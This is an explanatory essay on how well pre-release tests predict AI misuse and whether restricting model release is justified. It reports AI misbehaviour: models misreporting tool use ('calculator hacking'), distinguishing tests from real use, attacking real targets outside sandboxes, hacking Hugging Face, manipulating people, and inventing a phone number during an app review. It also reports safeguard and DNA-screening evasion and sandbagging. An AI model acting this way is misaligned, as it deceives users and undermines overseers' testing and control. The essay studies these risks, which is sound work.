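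For cyberattacks, the uncertainty about Fable 5's safeguards was bound to shrink soon after release, whether or not Anthropic wanted it to. The public competition amounted to about 1,000 hours of searching. If a hundred million people can use a model and one in a million of them spends ten hours trying to break it, those 100 people will together match that total.

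## The case that better tests can predict misuse

Restricted release is based on the assumption that tests will miss important uses, but a developer could also try to improve the tests. Many of the gaps in today's results come from faults that testers can correct, such as planting weaknesses for the model to find, testing safeguards in only one configuration, or failing to define the attacker. Before releasing a model, a developer might then learn roughly what a given kind of attacker could do with it, without having to foresee every use.

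Testers made progress on several of these faults in 2026. OpenAI has also published figures on how accurate one kind of forecast was, which is rare in this field.

### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute used to plant a vulnerable route in its cyber ranges for the model to find. Success on such a range shows that the model can find a route the range's designers had already thought of. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, in which the institute planted no route.

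Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the defences: separate systems of Windows accounts for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The agent starts without login details on a computer that can access the network but not the internet. Its only instruction is to recover the password hash (a stored, scrambled form of the password) for the administrator account that controls the research systems.

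GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. All three models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public could get them to do.

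The newest model's result is unlikely to be luck. It succeeded in all 12 runs, so if the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The cost is also low enough that a lone criminal who somehow got hold of a version without safeguards could afford it.

Zero Energy supports the case for better tests in two ways. First, the models found attacks that the testers had not prepared. According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A test can therefore reveal more than its designers imagined if they give the model enough freedom.

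The institute's results on the range, published on December 1, also give independent support to OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It settled on the rating before releasing the model in September. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before its release.

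The institute made an error in the router's settings that let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, the models started as an attacker who already has a foothold. This makes the range weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version will test the two starting points separately. But real administrators make such errors too, and this one got past a security design review by experts, so it may be one of the more realistic features of the range.

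Several other features made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. No people were watching for intruders, one of the Windows protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", so even its hardest range gives only a lower bound on what the models can do.

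Zero Energy also lost much of its value as a measure the first time the institute used it. It still distinguishes Sol from the Astra models, but it distinguishes the two Astra models only by time and cost. FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, has more room to measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model. If so, a developer predicting the next model's abilities can't assume that it will master the levels in order.

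### Testing each set of safeguards

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations because customers may get the same model with different safeguards. In one configuration, OpenAI had switched off the outer biological classifiers but left the model's trained refusals in place. A "railfree" variant had neither the classifiers nor the refusals. Others had all the safeguards that ordinary customers would get.

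SecureBio found the gap in the model's refusals when it tested whether an agent can evade screening of synthetic DNA orders. With the classifiers off, the early variant refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models tested this way had refused all of them. The model's ability had hardly changed, with its railfree variant scoring 69.8% on the task and GPT-6 Astra's scoring 72.8%.

The early variant sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio considers this only partial protection, because the user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous sequence.

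This is a good example of pre-release testing working as intended. Outsiders found a specific weakness within days, and the developer corrected it before releasing the model to the public. But SecureBio confirmed the correction with the same benchmark that had exposed the weakness. A model that refuses every request on a known task may still help with a related one, so the second result is less reassuring than a perfect score on a new test would have been.

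*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that every developer report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model. It also points out that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Those omissions matter for a product like Astra, where a vetted account can do far more than an ordinary one, because a criminal who takes over a vetted account doesn't need to defeat the safeguards on ordinary accounts.

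Safeguards also change while the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. During the three months SecureBio took to finish the test, refusals of dangerous questions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had added a new layer of blocking. The model still answered harmless questions as readily as before. This change was an improvement, but a developer could also loosen a filter after testing. Safeguard results therefore need a date and a description of the configuration, and the tests need to be repeated.

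### Saying who the attacker is

When testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, they learn mainly about attackers no more capable than themselves. Developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they specify this before testing, much as medical researchers register the analysis for a clinical trial before they see the data. The proposal describes an attacker by six attributes, each with several levels: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

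SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the railfree variant of Sol identified a way past certain DNA screening systems, but that a malicious actor would find it inconvenient to use. How much protection that inconvenience offers depends on the attacker. It might stop an impulsive individual with a few hundred dollars, but a funded group with a year to spare would presumably put up with it. If the verdict came with a stated attacker profile, readers could tell which of these cases it covers.

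The choice of test implies a profile of the attacker, even if nobody writes it down. Zhang distinguishes automated assessments, red-teaming by experts and uplift trials with human participants, and argues that each models a different attacker. A benchmark that an agent works through alone represents an attacker who starts the agent and doesn't intervene. Expert red-teaming represents an attacker who already knows a great deal, so it can't show how much a model would help a beginner.

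Uplift trials measure more directly how much a model helps beginners. Researchers recruit people with roughly the skills of the attacker they are worried about, then randomly assign some to work with the model and the rest to work with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference between the two groups' results is the estimate of uplift. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise had no such comparison group.

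Such trials need many participants when the task is hard. Suppose 5% of people can complete a task without the model and 15% can complete it with the model. The model triples the success rate, but researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With ten people in each group, they would quite likely see no successes without the model and one or two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small trial can therefore find no significant uplift even when the model has a large and worrying effect.

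A trial also takes time, and by the end the developer may have a better model. The participants are law-abiding volunteers who practise on a harmless substitute for the real task, using whatever tools the researchers give them. These trials are probably the best available evidence on how much a model helps a particular kind of person, but each result applies only to one model, one set of tools and one stage of the work.

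The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns part of this reasoning into commitments that companies can sign. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods, including scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, and to guard against sandbagging. Their elicitation should at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and they should test the model with tools equivalent to those it is expected to have in use. They should also monitor the model after release for signs that its risks have changed.

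A company can hardly match an attacker's elicitation without first deciding who the attacker is, so the Code pushes developers toward the kind of profile that Zhang recommends. The Code is less demanding about tools, because the "expected" use is whatever the developer expects. Developers will discover anything else that users connect only by monitoring the model after release.

### Replaying old conversations with the new model

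Cyber ranges and uplift trials measure what could happen. Developers also want to know how often a model will misbehave once millions of people are using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI has tried to forecast this from the conversations that people had with its earlier models. The procedure has five steps:

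1. The testers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. They cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the testers haven't seen before.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The testers record the resulting rates as their forecast.
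5. After release, the testers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

The last step sets the method apart from most pre-release tests because it lets everyone see how wrong the forecast was. Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including forbidden sexual content and lying to the user about the use of tools. For the last model, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

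Among categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the subset that OpenAI's existing tests also cover, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble in the past.

The predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so anyone who knows which are common can produce a high correlation. A harder test is whether the simulation is more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay as it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.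 Forecasts are most useful in those categories, although a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment. They also found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

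Replaying conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would therefore find it much harder to tell when to do so.

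Tool use is harder to replay than text. An agent's next step may depend on a file or website that has since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. So OpenAI's researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra information, the figure was only 11.6%.

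This is an impressive result, but it comes from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, which the company had recorded in detail. No such records exist for a tool that hasn't been built yet. Williams and colleagues list new third-party tools among the changes that could make past conversations a poor guide, and they warn against assuming that the method will still work when what a model can do or connect to suddenly changes.

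Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. They could instead oversample the riskier conversations and adjust their estimates to account for this, but that works only if the old conversations include some that would trigger the failure.

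Deliberate misuse is the hardest kind to predict. The main study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and all traffic through the API, the interface that programmers use to build a model into their own software. A careful attacker's conversations would probably be excluded, and those of anyone who connects the model to home-made tools almost certainly would be. Attackers also adapt. Someone who wanted help that the old model couldn't give may never have asked for it, and the simulation ends after a single reply, whereas an attacker would keep going.

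Deployment simulation is good evidence that developers can forecast common misbehaviour in ordinary use, including some that their older tests got wrong. It has not yet forecast a serious attack, and the data it now uses are badly suited to that. Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, though forecasts made with it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made with OpenAI's recent data.

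### Tests outside the laboratory

Past conversations can't show what an agent would do with a long task that nobody has given it before. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend trying such tasks in the real world. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few long, messy tasks, usually with live services and real users. People may step in when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read its logs instead of relying on a single score.

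Benchmarks can make agents look weaker than they are. An agent that could do a task may still fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or reaches a limit on requests. Testers can't step in to help across hundreds of benchmark tasks, but they can in a single long trial. An attacker could also step in, so this type of test resembles misuse more closely than a fully automatic one does.

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code and a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded after one avoidable intervention, which it needed because it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review process. The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all of the total was spent on repeatedly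 checking whether Apple had finished the review.

The researchers concluded that if an agent can publish one app so cheaply, spammers may soon submit apps in large numbers. They therefore told Apple about the result four weeks before making it public. This is a practical form of prediction because it identifies a likely abuse and the organisation that has to deal with it, although it doesn't establish when the spam will arrive or how much there will be.

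Kapoor and colleagues present such trials as a way to find the upper bound of what agents can do. As in OpenAI's use of the phrase, "upper bound" here means the best result anyone has obtained so far. The researchers also acknowledge that a trial with one or two runs can't reliably rank models or show how often an agent would succeed, and that outsiders may be unable to repeat it because the internet has since changed.

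A more basic obstacle for serious misuse is that nobody can responsibly test an agent by having it attack a real hospital. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites several incidents in which models attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to stay inside a simulation. For its own test of Astra, the institute used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so that none of the agent's actions could reach anything real. That is much safer, but it gives up the realism that open-world evaluations are meant to provide. Open-world evaluations suit abuses whose last step is harmless when a researcher takes it, such as publishing a simple app.

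### Bounding the worst plausible case

Even if testers adopted all of these improvements, no cyber range or archive of conversations would contain tools that have not yet been written, or the plans of a user determined enough to spend months on an attack. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, put the objection to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. Zhang reports that Krueger accepted that tests can show an AI system to be dangerous, but said "they cannot show that it is safe". He expected no amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

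Defenders of testing can reply that a developer needs to know how bad the worst plausible case is, and doesn't need a list of every future use. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for some kinds of misuse, if strong testers fail, weaker attackers will probably fail too. A developer can use this inference to judge the worst case. Outsiders could check that the testers really were stronger by comparing them with the attacker on each of Zhang's six attributes.

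Testers' advantage has to come from stronger attempts, because repeating ordinary ones would take too many attempts. If 1,000 attackers will each try once, and a developer wants the chance of even one success to be below 5%, each attempt must succeed less than once in 20,000 times. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers no better than the attackers would have to fail about 60,000 times in a row. A small team of experts using a version of the model without safeguards might provide the same reassurance in a few weeks, but only if they are much better than the attackers they stand in for.

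This reply is sound when the testers fail, but it does little for a model that succeeds, as both Astra models did on Zero Energy. To prevent cyberattacks, the developer then has to rely on its safeguards and on choosing who can use the model. Developers may be approaching the same position with biological and other weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" under its existing approach.

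New tools also weaken the reply, because the testers' advantage depends on the tools available when they run their tests. A good enough tool released later could give attackers that advantage. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests when an important tool appears and narrow access if the model now succeeds. Developers cannot narrow access to a model whose weights are already public.

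## The case that weak prediction does not justify restricted release

Many critics of restricted release accept that developers can't foresee everything users will do with a model. But most of them think that restriction is an overreaction, that it protects the wrong people, or that the effort should go into defending the systems attackers target, while others think restriction does far too little.

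### How dangerous Mythos Preview really was

Some security experts doubted that Claude Mythos Preview was much more dangerous than models already available. If they were right, withholding it did little to protect anyone. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's account "marketing hype". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer software curl, called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

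The most thorough outside examination is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked separately at finding flaws in software and at turning known flaws into working exploits. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

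Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable, and that GPT-5.5 had come out without causing a catastrophe. Epoch traced part of this disagreement to confusion between versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks were also so close to saturation that they hid the difference. On ExploitBench, which was not close to saturation, Mythos Preview reached the highest tier on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to the penetration tester's essay.

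It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch counted 142% more serious flaws in April than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so they were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it did better than the AI scanners he had already used.

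New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl because so many people and tools have already searched it. By contrast, the penetration tester's essay credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April. Epoch concluded that the model's clearest advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside firms confirmed about 91% of the 1,900 candidate flaws they reviewed, which fits Epoch's view.

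Companies that sell AI security tools have made a different argument, that cheap models can find the same flaws if someone builds a good system around them. Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, concludes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat is the system, not the model". In an experiment he describes, AISLE took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them with public weights. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years in another operating system, OpenBSD.

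Fort acknowledges that this experiment left out much of the work. The models received the right piece of code, sometimes with a hint about what to look for, and did not have to build an exploit. After a reader asked about false alarms, AISLE also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one model consistently recognised it as safe, and three reported a flaw in every run. False alarms matter because most code is sound. If one function in a thousand has a flaw, a tool that wrongly flags one sound function in ten will produce about 100 false alarms for each real flaw.

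In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep gave five publicly available models a harder version of the task. Each model received the whole file and had eight attempts to find each of the same two flaws. The models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 runs, and they never fully explained the flaw. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them the function itself. On the FreeBSD flaw, all three commercial models then identified the type of error every time.

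Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* shows how much the scaffold can change such results. Vidoc had a model divide each file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could read the rest of the code. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts with this scaffold, though it had missed the flaw in all eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test. Vidoc reproduced three of the five showcased cases it tried with at least one public model, and only partly reproduced the other two. Its results table doesn't show how many false alarms came from the other chunks, and Vidoc did not attempt the full exploits.

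The ranking of models also depends on the task. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 set-ups at finding one kind of known flaw, which lets a website's users open other people's records. Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others, so its exact position means little, but a model that does poorly on one kind of flaw may still do well on another.

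These experiments weaken the case for restricting a single model, because an attacker with a good scaffold could find some of the same flaws with another model. But they also strengthen one premise of that case, which is that a developer testing a model with a simple scaffold may badly underestimate what users can do with it. Opus 4.6 went from no successes to three out of three when someone reorganised its work.

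The charge of overstatement does not hold up for exploits, which were Anthropic's main worry. None of the replications produced a working exploit, and Epoch found its largest improvement in this area. Epoch expects that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Uncertainty that never ends

Every model has uses that its developer didn't foresee. If that justified restricting one model, it would justify restricting all of them, including those that turned out to be harmless. It would also justify restricting them indefinitely, because no amount of testing completely removes the uncertainty about how a model will be used.

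Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a version of this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They mainly argue against government limits on what companies may release. They don't rule out precaution, but they think it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened, especially when a less restrictive measure would work. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would restrict models with public weights, require approval for each release, or limit where researchers can travel. If supporters can't name a stopping point, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for restriction to grow as models improve.

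People who hold this view cite earlier cases in which governments went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

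Supporters of restricted release can reply that they have never relied on uncertainty alone. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview after its tests found a specific dangerous ability. That explains why a restriction begins, but supporters still need to explain when it should end.

A developer could give the restriction an end point by deciding each month whether to renew it. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm that attackers would do with unrestricted access, and *r* the share of that harm that one more month of restriction would prevent. Another month is worthwhile if *p* × *H* × *r* is greater than the month's cost to legitimate users. For example, if *p* is 10%, *H* is $10 billion and *r* is 2%, another month is worthwhile if it costs legitimate users less than $20 million.

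Weak tests affect only *p*, because they leave the developer unable to lower it much. Whatever the tests show, *r* falls as defenders fix their systems and reaches zero once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. The restriction should end then, even if the developer is still uncertain about *p* and *H*. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a developer could at least publish the conditions under which it would lift a restriction. OpenAI made wider access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity features depend on its own confidence in the adjustment of its safeguards, a condition nobody outside the company can check.

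### Who gets protected, and who benefits

Under a restricted release, the developer decides which defenders get help first. Fort worries that treating Mythos Preview as indispensable could "concentrate a critical defensive capability behind a single API" and discourage other organisations from using the tools they already have. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often have weak defences. They consider Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

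Anthropic can reply that it chose partners who maintain widely used software. When one of them fixes a flaw in an operating system, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even though no hospital had access to the model. This is a good answer for flaws in shared software, but it doesn't help with a hospital's own booking website, reused passwords, or computers that nobody updates.

The government has also helped choose who gets access. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had allowed Anthropic to restore Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of government-approved organisations and had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. A government may choose more fairly than a company looking for customers, but the organisations it leaves out still lack access.

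Critics also suspect a commercial motive, because news that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its developer and encourages customers to buy later versions. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at the AI newsletter Transformer, raised a related suspicion in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). He wrote that a draft AI bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out". The bill would arguably have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

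Hashim's example suggests that commercial interest can favour fewer restrictions as well as more. The pressure to release quickly may be stronger than the incentive to restrict. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. A company that withholds its best model gives up sales while its competitors catch up, so restriction is profitable only if the publicity is worth a great deal.

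The critics have interests too. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep sell security products, and the first two would benefit if customers believed they didn't need Anthropic's restricted model. The penetration tester notes that Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE, whose research was his main evidence for calling the announcement hype. Benchmarks that outsiders can run are therefore more useful than arguments about motives, and their results on exploits support Anthropic. Motives matter more where outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement, such as on which organisations get access and when.

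### If similar abilities arrive within months

Restriction also does little good if comparable models soon become available elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a range of defences and think resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central. By resilience they mean society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

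Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight essay argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to control nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because they require enriched uranium. Developing AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and a rival state can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding controls, and a single discovery that made models cheaper to train could make all of them ineffective.

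Stronger defences, by contrast, work against attackers whatever model they use, and even if they use none. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society responded to early internet worms, which did billions of dollars of damage, by improving software security rather than restricting access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at distributing fixes. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. The research organisation RAND makes a similar case for resilience at the national level, drawing on the history of civil defence and on preparations for terrorism after September 11, 2001.

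Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that defenders already use tools with superhuman abilities. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can use them for free, but defenders have benefited more than attackers because defenders have better access to the software. AISLE likewise says that the defensive ability people feared losing "was never locked inside Mythos in the first place".

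Fuzzers are a better comparison for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer produces a crash, which a skilled person usually still has to turn into an attack. Mythos Preview's largest advance was in that second step. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers don't face the delays organisations do in adopting new technology. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to approve and install a defensive tool.

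The best reply to the resilience argument is that defences take time to build, and restricting release can provide some of that time. The value of a few months depends on how fast defenders work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one open-weight model trailed a comparable closed one in cybersecurity by five months, though AISI doesn't treat this as a forecast for models like Mythos Preview. Suppose defenders have that long. If half of the machines that are still vulnerable install a fix each month, about 3% remain vulnerable after five months, compared with 59% if a tenth of them do. The same delay can therefore help a lot with web browsers, which usually update themselves, but makes almost no difference for factory equipment that nobody updates.

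Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this reply. They write that restricting access might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. So they disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about where most of the money and attention should go. But their explanation of why governments neglect resilience is also a reason not to rely on it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the US federal government does badly, while an administration can restrict a few companies on its own authority. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, governments may waste any time a restriction provides, but governments may be equally unprepared without one.

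### If restricted release is too weak

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks companies should not make these decisions at all. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said a developer should have to convince independent experts that training a system, and later releasing it, would be safe. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require developers to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. An open letter that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed in October also called for companies to make AI breaches public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

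At present, a developer can usually release a model if its tests don't find an unacceptable danger, so a weak test makes release easier. Bengio's proposal would require the developer to demonstrate safety, and a weak test wouldn't provide the evidence for that. Staged release doesn't shift the burden of proof, because the company still decides when it knows enough to give more people access.

Bengio goes further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an article addressed to AI researchers, writing that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would require a halt, because no test could reduce the risk from a capable model to zero. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and rejects the claim that each company has to keep going because its competitors will. He writes mainly about agents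 that escape human control, but also counts catastrophic misuse among the dangers.

Restricting a model's release also doesn't prevent incidents during the developer's own use of it. Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August, cites hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. Because the developer runs a model before anyone else does, Bengio wants experts to examine a system before training as well as before deployment.

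US Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system requiring developers to get outside approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and foreign interference, and failed both times. He also supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They describe two rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the less prescriptive FRONTIER Act, which would also let the government block dangerous models.

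A regulator approving models would have to use much the same tests as the developer. If these tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, the regulator would have only that lower bound to go on. A regulator that required proof of safety would approve no capable model, so licensing would amount to a halt. One that accepted reasonable assurance would have to decide how much danger to tolerate, as companies do now with their capability thresholds.

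Bengio's comparison with medicine offers a partial answer. Regulators approve drugs without proof that they are safe for every patient, relying on trials, limits on who can prescribe them, and monitoring after approval. But attackers will look for harmful uses of a model and change their methods when one stops working, which patients and doctors generally don't do with drugs. Drug trials therefore predict a drug's later effects better than tests of a model predict its misuse.

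An outside regulator would still have the important advantage of not profiting from the release. It could also demand access to internal versions and records that companies don't have to share with voluntary testers. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn that licensing would give governments continuing authority over what people can build and publish. Official intervention can also be crude, as when the US order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for all its users. Bengio doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, which leaves the companies' own restrictions as the main protection for now.

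### The factual disputes underneath

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk people should accept in exchange for useful products. But much of it would narrow if people agreed on the facts, such as how much tools and scaffolds add to a model's abilities. The more they add, the less a developer learns from testing a model without them, and the less it achieves by withholding that model if people can build equally good systems around other models.

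Another question is whether tests predict the misuse that follows a release. If they do, a developer can restrict a particular ability and explain why, and a regulator has evidence on which to base a licence. If they don't, developers and regulators will sometimes block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. The remaining dispute is whether delaying a release helps, which depends on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers get comparable models from someone else.

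## How much tools and scaffolding change what a model can do

Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw with Vidoc's scaffold but not with Semgrep's simpler set-up, though this comparison rests on only eleven runs. Other researchers have measured the effects of scaffolds, tools and budgets over many thousands of runs. Some gains were large enough to change a judgment of how dangerous a model is, but in many cases a more elaborate set-up added nothing or made the model perform worse.

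### The lower bound, stated exactly

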